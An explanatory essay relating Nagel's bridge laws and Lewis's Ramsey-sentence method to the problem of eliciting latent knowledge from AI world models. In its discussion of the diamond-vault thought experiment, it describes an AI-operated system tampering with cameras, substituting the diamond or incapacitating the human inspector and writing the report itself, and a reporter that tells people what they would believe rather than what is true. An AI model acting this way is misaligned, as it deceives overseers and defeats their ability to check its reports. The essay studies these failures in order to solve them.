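# Bridge laws and intertheoretic reduction as models for translating human questions into an AI's ontology

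## The problem of asking a machine questions in human terms

A bridge law is a statement that links a term of one theory to terms of another. The usual example links a gas's temperature to its molecules' mean kinetic energy, with the two in direct proportion. "Temperature" belongs to thermodynamics, the older theory of heat, which does not involve molecules. "Mean kinetic energy" belongs to the later theory that treats a gas as molecules in motion. The bridge law allows a physicist to derive laws of thermodynamics from laws of the later theory. Philosophers of science call such a derivation a reduction, and since the middle of the twentieth century they have argued over what bridge laws are, when they exist and how much they explain.

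A similar problem arises in AI safety research. A person asks a machine a question in everyday words, but the machine computes its answer from a model of the world learned from data, whose variables may not correspond to any of those words. Something has to translate between the two vocabularies, and if the translation is wrong, the person gets the answer to a different question without noticing.

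### Learned models and their ontologies

Engineers create such a world model by training a neural network instead of writing the model by hand. The network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and it is trained to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the next second of a video. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers that make the predictions more accurate. During training, the network comes to compute intermediate quantities that track things in the world, because tracking them helps prediction. Those quantities and the relations between them are the machine model. A question-answering system adds a component that uses them to work out an answer to a question.

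An ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a theory or model uses to describe the world. An accountant may describe a sheet of paper as an invoice, while a chemist describes it as cellulose and ink. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described a problem that can arise when an artificial agent replaces its model of the world with a better one. If the agent's goal refers to entities in the old model, the goal may no longer be well-defined, and the agent cannot plan towards it until something resolves the crisis. A person who questions a machine faces the same kind of gap, but between two ontologies that exist at the same time, one in the person's beliefs and one in the network.

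Human concepts grew out of language, practical life and science, while gradient descent keeps whatever predicts well, so a machine's concepts may differ from ours. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) found no particular reason why the two processes should arrive at the same knowledge for the same effort. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds might be far easier than training one that can also explain why.

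The mismatch could take several forms. People might think in terms of rigid bodies while the machine model has only atoms. Or the machine model might be higher-level than ours, and forecast the course of a society from regularities that don't involve individual beliefs. Christiano and his co-authors found the atoms case useful to picture but unlikely, and worried much more about models so messy that a person would not recognise their parts as abstractions of any kind. Their view is still a guess about future systems, but the atoms case is enough to show the difficulty.

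### The diamond in the vault

The 2021 report builds its argument on a hypothetical security system, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protect a diamond. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. It uses a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

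The weakness here is that people rate footage. A search through enough action sequences may find some after which the footage looks fine but the diamond is gone, perhaps because a fake has replaced it or somebody has tampered with the camera. More cameras make this harder, and so does sending a person to look. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a human inspector is just another sensor. In the worst case, the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

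The predictor's internal state, however, should contain what the footage leaves out. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, then the tampering must be represented somewhere in its variables. Researchers call such information latent knowledge because the model uses it to predict but does not show it in its outputs. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report it. The obvious method is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" People cannot label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer and hope it still answers correctly on harder ones.

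Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in that training:

- The **direct translator** works out from the predictor's variables what is true of the diamond, and answers accordingly.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer.

To make the difference exact, the report supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with probabilities attached. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and looks up which of the human's values matches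 its location. The human simulator ignores the points, runs the footage through a copy of the human's net and reports the result.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on easy scenes, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that gradient descent reduces). If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss.

Christiano and colleagues considered several repairs. One was to have the person who operated the vault supply the labels, since that person knows what trick was played. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts would catch the same trick, so it would still match the labels. Another was to use AI assistants to teach people more science. People could then recognise more tricks, but the predictor might still rely on some fact, about transistors for example, that no human-understandable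 model contains.

The report also considers whether training could favour the simpler reporter. Intuitively, the direct translator should be simpler, since it needs only a dictionary while the human simulator needs the whole of human reasoning about the scene, but the dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies move apart. The report gives an example in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they describe the world in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, which grows in proportion to the object's size, whereas a human simulator must store only how the objects behave, which grows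 more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator is the shorter program, so training that favours simplicity would select it over the direct translator.

These theoretical counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a later commentary, explains the fault a little differently. It describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to reason by itself instead of looking at the predictor, and says such a reporter will not get beyond the level of the questions it was trained on.

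The problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof that no training strategy yields an honest agent with certainty if the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, even when every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, so the difficulty it identifies would remain even with a perfect translation between their concepts, and it does not address how to find that translation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which starts from the same pair of reporters, collects more hopeful evidence from earlier work that language models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. In 2022, for example, researchers found directions in a network's internal activity that recover information about truth without any labels for it. But language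 models learn from human text, so they are the systems in which we would most expect to find human concepts. It is much less clear how far the evidence applies to a network trained on raw video or physical measurements.

### A vault with four variables

A real predictor would have an enormous number of variables. The logic of the problem survives in a version with four, each of which is either 1 or 0:

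- m1 is 1 if a diamond's carbon lattice (the regular arrangement of atoms that makes diamond diamond) sits on the pedestal.
- m2 is 1 if the camera image shows a diamond.
- m3 is 1 if an inspector would say that the diamond is there, going by the evidence available to a person.
- m4 is 1 if the weight sensor gives the reading that the diamond would give.

In this version the direct translator answers "yes" when m1 is 1, and the human simulator does so when m3 is 1. The simulator could infer m3 from the camera image, as the reporter in the original story does, or read it directly, because a predictor that deals with people will probably need some model of what they say. Suppose the inspector trusts the picture.

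| Situation | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| A clumsy theft in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| A thief leaves a glass copy of the same weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and replays old footage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

Four two-valued variables have 16 possible combinations, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules for answering yes or no. If the training scenes are all of the first two kinds, they fix the answer for only two combinations, which leaves 2^14, or 16,384, rules that fit the training data without error. Most of these are absurd, and a mild preference for simplicity would eliminate them. It would not decide between "m1 is 1", "m2 is 1", "m3 is 1" and "m4 is 1", since each of these rules depends on a single variable.

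### Translation as a bridge law

The human theory is the body of beliefs that gives the asker's words their use. For "diamond", this includes the beliefs that diamonds are hard, that people want to steal them, and that a diamond nobody touches stays where it is. In the comparison with physics, the human theory corresponds to thermodynamics, the theory that physicists reduce, and the machine model corresponds to the theory of molecules, the theory they reduce it to. A translation is a rule that assigns to each human question a condition on the machine model that settles its answer, and it corresponds to the bridge laws. In the small vault, one such law would be that the diamond is in the vault if and only if m1 is 1.

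Besides matching up words, a bridge law should let one theory's laws follow from the other's. People expect that a diamond which is in the vault ten minutes from now will very probably still be there a minute later. Suppose the bridge law links "the diamond is in the vault" to m1, and m1 keeps its value in the machine model from one moment to the next unless some action changes it. The human expectation then follows from that regularity and the bridge law. If the bridge law had instead linked the sentence to a variable that changes at random, the expectation would not follow, and that would be evidence against the link.

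AI researchers also have reason to want a theory of such links. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the machine's model predicts well because its parts correspond to reality in some way, that the human's model does too, and that a translation should chain the two correspondences together. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up to their report, also assumes that both models reflect some underlying reality and that a mapping between them exists. Philosophers of science have spent decades studying what such a mapping has to be like, and cases where it seems to be missing.

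The comparison fails in two places. First, a derivation needs premises, and the machine model does not consist of sentences and laws that could serve as premises. A physicist can write down premises about molecules, but a trained network is a mass of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. The Bayes net in the vault story is a deliberate simplification by Christiano and colleagues, who expected real predictors to mix heuristics, correlations and other kinds of reasoning in no tidy order. Someone would have to work out what "the laws of the machine model" are before deriving a human belief from them.

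Second, people may be unable to understand the machine's model, whereas the physicists who linked temperature to molecular motion understood both theories. But researchers can run the network on any input and record every number inside it, which nobody can do with a gas. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the source code of a simulation we live in, along with the means to run it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover such code unaided, but far less time to match its parts to familiar things. This relies on the hope that people would recognise the right match, and Christiano and colleagues say they want a description of how anyone would do so.

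Whether bridge laws are a good guide to machine answers depends on several questions, all of which arise in the small vault example. The first is whether a translation exists. I put m1 into the model myself, but a real predictor might have no variable, or manageable combination of variables, that plays the same role. If a translation does exist, the second question is whether anyone can distinguish it from rivals that fit the same evidence, as m2, m3 and m4 do on ordinary days. The third is whether it holds in new cases, such as the first theft by a competent thief.

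The last question is whether the answers are true when the translation is imperfect, as it is even with m1. If the diamond rolls off the pedestal onto the vault floor, m1 goes to 0 though the diamond is still in the vault. If a thief swaps in a different diamond, m1 stays at 1. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, and set the case aside as a borderline example of robbery. In the small vault m1 stays at 1 throughout, so the direct translator says "yes" every day, and it is hard to name the day that answer becomes false.

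## Nagel's model: deriving one theory from another through bridge laws

The standard account of bridge laws comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who sketched it in a 1949 essay, set it out in full in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and returned to it in 1970 to answer his critics. In the 1961 book, he defined reduction as the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually from a different domain. He took explaining a law to mean deducing it from other laws and assumptions. Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, list several ways in which the account fails, but still treat it as the shared background of every later discussion.

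Some reductions need no bridge laws. Galileo studied bodies falling near the ground, and Newton's mechanics covers those bodies along with the planets. Both work with positions, speeds and accelerations, so nobody has to translate anything. Nagel called such cases homogeneous and thought they rarely puzzled anyone. (Strictly speaking, only a close approximation to Galileo's law follows from Newton's theory.)

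In a heterogeneous case, the reduced theory has a term that the reducing theory lacks. For example, thermodynamics has the term "temperature", but the basic assumptions of mechanics do not. Nagel appealed to the logical rule that a valid deduction cannot have a term in its conclusion that is absent from its premises, and he drew two conditions from it. Connectability requires extra assumptions, which later writers call bridge laws, that relate each missing term to terms in the reducing theory. Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory and these assumptions.

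The rule has exceptions, which Nagel addressed in a long footnote. For example, logic permits inferring "S or T" from any statement S, where T can be about anything. But because this works for every T, a derivation of the gas law that relied on such an inference would also yield the law's denial. That is possible only if the theory of molecules contradicts itself.

Nagel also used the rule against Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle, and all the forces between them, and can predict the future in every detail. Nagel objected that if this intelligence reasons by logic alone, it cannot predict everything, because a conclusion about temperature contains a term that appears nowhere in its premises. Similarly, a machine with a perfect model of the atoms in the vault could not deduce the answer to a question containing the word "diamond" without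 a further premise linking that word to the terms of its model.

### The gas law, step by step

Nagel gave the derivation of the gas law in outline. With the textbook steps filled in, it starts with N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V. Take one molecule that crosses the box at speed u, hits a wall head-on and bounces straight back. The wall receives a momentum of 2mu. The molecule returns after travelling 2L, which takes a time 2L/u, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mu²/L. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L², so this molecule contributes mu²/V. Adding up all N molecules gives

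pV = N × m × (mean of u²).

The molecules move in three dimensions, and no direction is special, so the mean of u² is one third of the mean of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. If E stands for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, ½m × (mean of v²), then

pV = (2/3)NE.

Everything up to this point is physics, and temperature has not come into it. The experimental law for gases is pV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. Comparing the two equations suggests the bridge law

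E = (3/2)kT.

Substituting (3/2)kT for E turns pV = (2/3)NE into pV = NkT, which completes the reduction of this one law. The substitution is the only translation step.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the bridge law gives a molecule a mean energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. About 6 × 10²³ such molecules in a 24.9-litre box exert a pressure of roughly 100,000 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure.

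Pressure and volume needed no bridge law. Nagel held that "pressure" means the same in thermodynamics as in mechanics, so a question about pressure could be asked in the molecular theory without translation. Even in a heterogeneous reduction, only some of the words need translating. A question to the vault's predictor about the brightness of a pixel in the footage might also need no translation.

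The derivation's idealizations are part of its physical model. It treats the molecules as perfectly elastic spheres, tiny compared with the distances between them, that exert no forces except when they collide. It also needs a statistical assumption about how positions and velocities are distributed, which justifies treating all directions alike. Real gases depart from the derived law, especially near the point where they turn liquid. If physicists give the molecules some size and mutual attraction, they can derive the more accurate van der Waals law without changing E = (3/2)kT. So when a derived law fits badly, the fault may be in the physical model rather than the translation.

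### Meaning, convention or fact

Nagel considered three interpretations of a bridge law such as E = (3/2)kT. It might spell out what "temperature" means, it might be a convention that scientists stipulate, or it might be an empirical hypothesis that experiments could refute.

Nagel rejected the idea that the bridge law linking temperature to mean molecular kinetic energy gives the meaning of "temperature". People who say that the milk is at 10 °C know how to use a thermometer, but most know nothing about the molecules in milk, so they can hardly be talking about molecular energies.

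Nagel refused to classify the temperature law as simply a convention or a hypothesis, because its status depends on how a physicist presents the theory. Suppose the law, by which E is proportional to T, is the only link between the molecular theory and anything measurable. Then the only way to find E is to read a thermometer and apply the law, so no measurement could show the law to be wrong, and it works as a convention. But if the physicist has also linked molecular quantities to viscosity and heat flow, E can be calculated from measurements of those, without a thermometer. The law is then a hypothesis, because one can test whether E is proportional to T.

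The labels people give to train a reporter can also work either way. They attach the word "diamond" to some condition on the machine model. If this is the only link between human words and the model, nothing inside the model can show that it is wrong. If researchers have also attached "weight", "glass" and "carry out of the building", the model's regularities connect these to whatever condition the researchers matched with "diamond", so the match could turn out to be false.

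Nagel also took up the objection that scientists now simply define temperature as mean molecular energy, so no bridge law is necessary. He replied that this gives the word a new sense, whereas the gas law was about temperature in the old sense. The derived sentence therefore looks like the gas law but means something else. Anderson, in *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of course slides on Nagel's chapter, adds that one would still have to show that the two senses are coextensive, meaning true of exactly the same cases. Similarly, a reporter that answers "yes, the diamond is in the vault" whenever the camera image shows one gives the answer the person hoped for, but with a different meaning.

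In 1962 Paul Feyerabend took the point about meaning much further. He held that the meaning of every term depends on the whole theory it belongs to, so a term cannot keep its meaning from one theory to the next, and the deduction fails. As Hüttemann and Love point out, this argument rests on a controversial view of meaning. It also does little to undermine a bridge law read as a hypothesis, since on that reading the two expressions differ in meaning anyway and go together only as a matter of fact. By 1970 Nagel described bridge laws as stating either that two properties are identical or that a law of nature connects the things two terms apply to. The choice between these matters when a translation is applied to unfamiliar cases.

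### When a derivation is worth something

Nagel added nonformal conditions because any law can be deduced from premises chosen for the purpose. There should be independent evidence for the reducing theory, and the reduction should be fertile, meaning that it should suggest new laws, correct old ones, or show that laws which seemed separate depend on one another.

He explained why with the gas law. If that law were the only one physicists could derive from the theory of molecules, he wrote, the theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". The bridge law's only support would be the gas law it was introduced to derive. Suppose experiments had instead shown that pV equals Nk times the square root of T. A physicist could have set E equal to (3/2)k times the square root of T and derived that law just as easily. A physicist with only one law to derive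 can always choose a bridge law that makes the derivation work.

Other laws remove this freedom. If E = (3/2)kT, then warming a mole of helium by one degree at constant volume should take about 12.5 joules, and measurements agree. Nagel's own example was Avogadro's number, which fixes the number of molecules in a given amount of gas. Physicists can calculate it from heat measurements, Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid) and crystal structure, and the results agree well.

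Nagel also held that whether one theory reduces to another depends on when the question is asked. Thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics that Boltzmann helped to create, but not to the mechanics of 1700, which lacked its assumptions about molecules. This suggests that a translation of human questions into an AI's ontology is specific to one trained model and needs checking again after further training.

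### Objections

Three of the objections to Nagel's model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* concern logical form. Every theory follows from itself, so every theory would reduce to itself. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every theory would reduce to any inconsistent one. And two theories may each follow from the other, so each would reduce to the other, although reduction should run in only one direction.

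These objections would be serious if derivability were the whole account. An inconsistent theory fails the demand for evidence, since no observation can support a theory that implies both the observation and its opposite. A good theory deduced from itself passes that test, but the deduction yields nothing new and so is not fertile. Requiring fertility also usually means that reduction runs in only one direction, though two theories that said the same thing in different words would still reduce to each other. That mutual reduction would help someone who wants a question answered.

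A related and more troublesome complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* attributes to Sahotra Sarkar, is that Nagel set no limits on the auxiliary assumptions a derivation may use. If they are rich enough, the reduced theory can be derived from them alone, without the reducing theory. The reporter described in the previous section, which does its own reasoning and ignores the predictor, has the same defect.

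New Wave reductionists, among them Paul Churchland and John Bickle, argued that Nagel had the order of discovery backwards, because scientists first notice that two theories behave alike and then infer the bridge laws. Nagel's own text comes close to this view, since in his derivation the comparison of two finished equations suggests the link. Van Riel, in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model* (2011), argues more generally that the official model conflicts with the careful remarks Nagel made while developing it. But the order does affect the evidence, because someone who chose a bridge law for delivering a certain law cannot then cite that law in its favour. Similarly, a reporter's success on its training scenes is weak evidence that it has found the right condition, because gradient descent selected the condition for that success.

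Nagel's critics also say that theories are not sets of sentences. Nagel required explicit statements with settled meanings, but conceded that working sciences rarely meet this ideal. Biology and psychology may have no tidy laws to derive. The structuralists, including C. Ulises Moulines, described a theory by the mathematical structures that satisfy it and defined reduction as a relation between such structures. Moulines himself recognized that two sets of structures might match by chance, and that the match would show nothing about the world unless the things the theories describe also correspond.

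The objection is strongest for a trained network, which contains no sentences at all. Researchers can partly answer it by writing the sentences themselves. They can run the network many times, record that whenever certain internal values take one form, certain others follow, and use such regularities as premises. Human beliefs about diamonds don't form a precise theory either. They are loose expectations with exceptions, so a derivation can at best show that they mostly hold.

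### What a question-answerer needs

Answering a single question requires less than a reduction does. If someone asks how hot the gas is, we can calculate the temperature from the machine's value for mean kinetic energy using E = (3/2)kT, without deriving the gas law. Similarly, the question about the diamond requires only a truth condition, which is a condition on the machine's model that holds exactly when the diamond is in the vault.

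John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1956 that if every term missing from the reducing theory has an "if and only if" link to it, the derivation is guaranteed. One can replace each missing term and, if the resulting law does not already follow from the reducing theory, add it to that theory. Nagel replied that such an addition might explain almost nothing, and that the link might run only one way, as in "if B, then A", where A is the missing term. In that case replacement fails, and so does the derivation. But a one-way link can still answer some questions. In the small vault, "if m1 is 1, a diamond is in the vault" justifies a "yes" whenever m1 is 1. When m1 is 0 it justifies neither answer, since the diamond may have rolled onto the vault floor.

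Deriving the laws of the human theory still gives evidence that a truth condition is the right one. The table compares four candidate bridge laws for "the diamond is in the vault", one for each variable: the lattice on the pedestal (m1), the camera image (m2), the inspector's verdict (m3) and the weight reading (m4). It shows which ordinary beliefs about diamonds are true in the machine model under each candidate, again assuming that the inspector trusts the picture, that the camera covers only the pedestal, and that every variable keeps its value when nobody interferes.

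| Human belief | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond that nobody touches stays where it is | true | true | true | true |
| Feeding the camera a picture of an empty pedestal does not remove the diamond | true | false | false | true |
| Unplugging the weight sensor does not remove the diamond | true | true | true | false |
| An inspector can say that the diamond is there when it is not | true | false | false | true |
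| A diamond that rolls off the pedestal is still in the vault | false | false | false | false |

The first belief does not separate the candidates, just as the gas law alone was not enough to determine the link between energy and temperature. The last does not separate them either, because it is false under all four. The other three do. The candidate m1 does best, and its one failure shows that the condition should be a diamond lattice anywhere inside the walls, which a model with four variables cannot express.

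The belief that inspectors can be mistaken is a problem for the human simulator, the reporter that answers with what a person would conclude. If "the diamond is there" just means that the inspector would say so, the inspector can never be wrong. Questioning the simulator would not reveal this problem. It would say that inspectors can make mistakes, because it answers from a copy of the human theory, which includes that belief. The test therefore has to examine the condition in the machine model that the reporter relies on.

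A subtler simulator would pass even this test by reporting what the best-informed person would conclude from all the sensors together. An ordinary inspector could then be wrong by the simulator's standard. Catching this simulator requires the belief, which people do hold if they think about it, that a diamond might be gone even though no evidence available to any person would show it.

A failed derivation is also inconclusive, since the bridge law, the machine model or the human belief may be wrong. Nagel expected a good reduction to correct the old theory in places.

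### Bridge hypotheses in AI theory

The idea of a bridge entered AI theory some years before the vault, through work on naturalized induction, the problem of designing a reasoner that treats its own computations as events in the world it reasons about. Rob Bensinger described this problem in a series of posts, starting from ideas of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) uses a toy agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours and tries to predict the next ones. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that the tiles are black, white or gray and change by fixed rules, and that the colours it sees come from its four neighbours. To connect the tiles to the colours it sees, Cai needs what Bensinger called a bridge hypothesis.

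Bensinger gave two combinations of physical rules and bridge rules that fit everything Cai has seen. In the first, black always looks cyan, white yellow and gray magenta, but the rules by which the tiles change contain several exceptions. In the second, the physical rules are simple (neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else happens), but a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. The two combinations predict different colours from then on. Simplifying the physics can complicate the bridge, and vice versa, so an agent has to weigh the complexity of both. Bensinger warned that an agent that allows arbitrarily complicated bridges could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. An agent that insists on very simple bridges will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like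 its own experiences.

He also argued against making the bridge a fixed axiom, since the designers are not certain of it themselves. In replies to comments on a later post, *Bridge Collapse* (2014), he described how an agent might go wrong if it treated its own mind as something outside the physical world. Such an agent might want paperclips, doctor its own camera to show them, and believe it had a godlike power to make real ones. The vault example involves the same kind of tampering, but there it deceives the person watching the footage.

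Cai's bridges link its physical model to its own perceptions, whereas a translator's must link the machine's model to somebody else's concepts. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) made a similar distinction in a footnote. He focused mainly on an agent that must reduce its own mental categories, because that problem is harder to avoid than the one a third party faces in reducing them.

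Cai can also test its bridge hypothesis against each new colour it sees, so evidence against a bad one builds up quickly. People can test a translation of "diamond" only in cases where they already know the answer, and they want to ask the machine about the other cases. Copying Bensinger's scheme exactly, by linking the machine's model to the questioner's perceptions, would not help. It would accurately predict what the person will see and conclude, but the human simulator already reports that.

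## Defining human concepts by their role: Ramsey sentences and Lewis's method

On Nagel's account, scientists add a bridge law to the reducing theory as an extra premise and then look for evidence that it is true. In two papers from the early 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis argued that they often don't need to do this. He held that a theory implicitly defines its own terms, and that once someone writes out the definitions, the bridge laws can follow from the reducing theory by logic. If this works for ordinary words like "diamond", someone questioning a machine could write down the role that diamonds play in human beliefs, and then look for whatever plays that role in the machine's model.

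### The detective's story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced the method with a murder mystery. A detective explains to a group of people how Mr. Body died. X, Y and Z plotted the murder together. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way, and the detective doesn't define them. They understand the names by the end because the detective has described three roles and used a name for whoever fills each one.

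Suppose the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This follows from what the names mean and what Plum, Peacock and Mustard did, so nobody needs to propose it as a hypothesis and defend it for its simplicity.

The detective could also have begun with "There are three people such that..." and left the names out. This version would explain the death just as well. It is the story's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who invented the device.

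### From a story to definitions

The general method comes from Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. It starts by writing the human theory as one long sentence,

T(t1, ..., tn; o1, ..., om).

The t's are the terms to define. The o's are all the other terms, which the audience already understands. Lewis used "o" for any old term, not just observational ones, so the o's include mathematical words and expressions like "because" and "it is a law that". He also rewrote every t as a name, so that "the gas is hot" becomes "the gas has heat".

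The next step is to replace each t with a variable. A list of things that makes the resulting formula true is a realization of the theory, and each thing on the list is the realizer of its role. The Ramsey sentence is the claim that there is at least one realization:

there are x1, ..., xn such that T(x1, ..., xn; o1, ..., om).

Any sentence without t's that follows from the original theory also follows from the Ramsey sentence, and vice versa. But the Ramsey sentence cannot help to explain what the t's mean, since it doesn't contain them. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used a second sentence for that, now called the Carnap sentence:

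if there are x1, ..., xn such that T(x1, ..., xn; o1, ..., om), then T(t1, ..., tn; o1, ..., om).

In the murder story, the Carnap sentence amounts to "if any three people did all this, X, Y and Z did". It leaves open whether anybody did. Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are equivalent to the original theory, and they separate its factual claim from its rule about words.

Lewis thought Carnap's rule was wrong in two cases. If nothing fits the theory, the rule leaves open what the names refer to. But we say without hesitation that there is no such thing as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off. If several lists fit, the rule tells us that the names refer to the members of one list, without telling us which. Lewis held that the names refer to nothing in either case, because a theorist who introduces a name for the occupant of a role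 implies that there is exactly one. This gives an explicit definition:

t1 = the x1 for which there are x2, ..., xn such that the list x1, ..., xn realizes T and no other list does.

The definitions of t2 and the rest have the same form. Because the method defines all the terms at once, it avoids a circle that had troubled earlier philosophers. Someone who believes it is raining tends to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, so a definition of that belief would mention the desire. An obvious way to define the desire, in turn, is to mention umbrellas and the belief that it is raining. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, explain that Lewis's method replaces both mental terms with variables in the same sentence, so only words like "rain" and "umbrella" need to be understood beforehand.

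### Deducing the bridge laws

Now take a second theory, T*, with terms r1, ..., rn of its own. Suppose T* implies that r1, ..., rn realize T and that nothing else does. The bridge laws then follow in one step:

- t1 is whatever fills the first role (by definition).
- r1 is what fills the first role (by T*).
- So t1 is r1.

The stock example is pain, defined as the state that injuries typically cause, that makes people avoid whatever injured them, and so on. If physiologists discover that the firing of certain nerve fibres, which philosophers call C-fibres, is the only state that fills this role, then pain is C-fibre firing, and nobody has to decide whether to adopt the identity. Butterfield and Gomes stress that the argument needs three vocabularies: mental words, physiological words, and ordinary words for injury and behaviour that connect the two. They believe philosophers of science usually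 distinguish only the reduced theory from the reducing one, and have neglected the method partly for this reason.

The gas law shows both the appeal and a danger of this method. If we treat p, V, N and k as understood, we can define temperature as the quantity x for which pV = Nkx. Molecular theory gives pV = (2/3)NE, where E is the mean molecular energy, so x must be 2E/3k, and the bridge law E = (3/2)kT follows by algebra. But this derivation is too easy, because the role consists of a single law, and Nagel's warning about dead wood applies to such roles. If the role also requires that temperature be what thermometers measure, and that two bodies in contact come to share the same value, then there may be no molecular quantity that fills it, so finding one is a discovery.

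One of Lewis's own examples is close to the case of a neural network. A theory of a machine consists of rules like "in state t1, this input makes the machine go into state t2 and produce that output". Later, an engineer works out the whole mechanism and finds mechanical states that obey the rules. Because the engineer's account is complete, it can also imply that no other states do. In another example, physiologists posit a hormone as an unknown substance that certain cells secrete and that controls certain reactions, and biochemists later find such a substance. To conclude that it is the hormone, they also need to know that those cells secrete nothing else that controls the reactions.

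For a neural network, this second premise is the harder one. Researchers can record every number inside the network, so their description is as complete as Lewis's method requires. But they would also have to rule out every other condition definable on those numbers. A computer can quickly check all 65,536 yes-or-no conditions for the small vault, but no one could check them all for a real network.

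Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, object that Lewis's method still relies on a bridge. Classical genetics describes genes by effects such as the colour of a blossom, while molecular biology describes stretches of DNA by the proteins that cells make from them. To recognize a stretch of DNA as the thing that fills the role of a gene, someone has to match the two descriptions of the effects. Their objection seems right. Lewis avoided the issue by assuming that scientists had introduced the terms of both theories with the same stock of old words. He also conceded that when T* does not imply the bridge laws, we can add them to T* and call the result a stronger reducing theory, but then we have posited them after all. So his method replaces the hypothesis that the diamond's presence corresponds to m1 with hypotheses about what in the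 machine model corresponds to the camera, the image and a theft.

### The role of the diamond

Here is a short human theory of the claim "the diamond is there", where "there" means on the pedestal:

1. Normally, a working camera shows the diamond when it is there and does not show it when it isn't.
2. Once it is there, it stays until something removes it.
3. Removing it makes the claim false even if the image is unchanged, and such removals can happen.

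The claim itself is what we want to define. "Camera", "working" and "image" are words we already understand, and so is the look of a diamond on a screen, which people can recognize without knowing whether the stone is real. "Removes" is awkward, because removing the diamond just means bringing it about that the diamond is no longer there. But Lewis's method can define several terms together, so we can treat "removes" as a second unknown. The Ramsey sentence is then:

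There is a state d and a kind of event r such that a working camera normally shows what looks like a diamond when, and only when, d holds; d holds until an event of kind r happens; and every event of kind r ends d, including some that do not change the image.

We can now try each variable of the machine model as d, and count any event that turns it from 1 to 0 as an r. We still assume that the inspector trusts the picture and that variables keep their values when nobody interferes.

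The lattice on the pedestal, m1, satisfies all three clauses. It satisfies the clause about removal because a thief who replays old footage can take the lattice without changing the image. The camera image, m2, trivially satisfies the clause about the camera, and it stays as it is until something changes it. But it fails the clause about removal, because nothing can set m2 to 0 without changing the image. The inspector's verdict, m3, fails for the same reason, since this inspector judges by the image.

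The weight reading, m4, satisfies every condition we have written down if pulling out the sensor's plug counts as a "removal". On normal days the reading is right exactly when the camera shows a diamond. It stays right until something changes it, and pulling the plug changes it without affecting the image.

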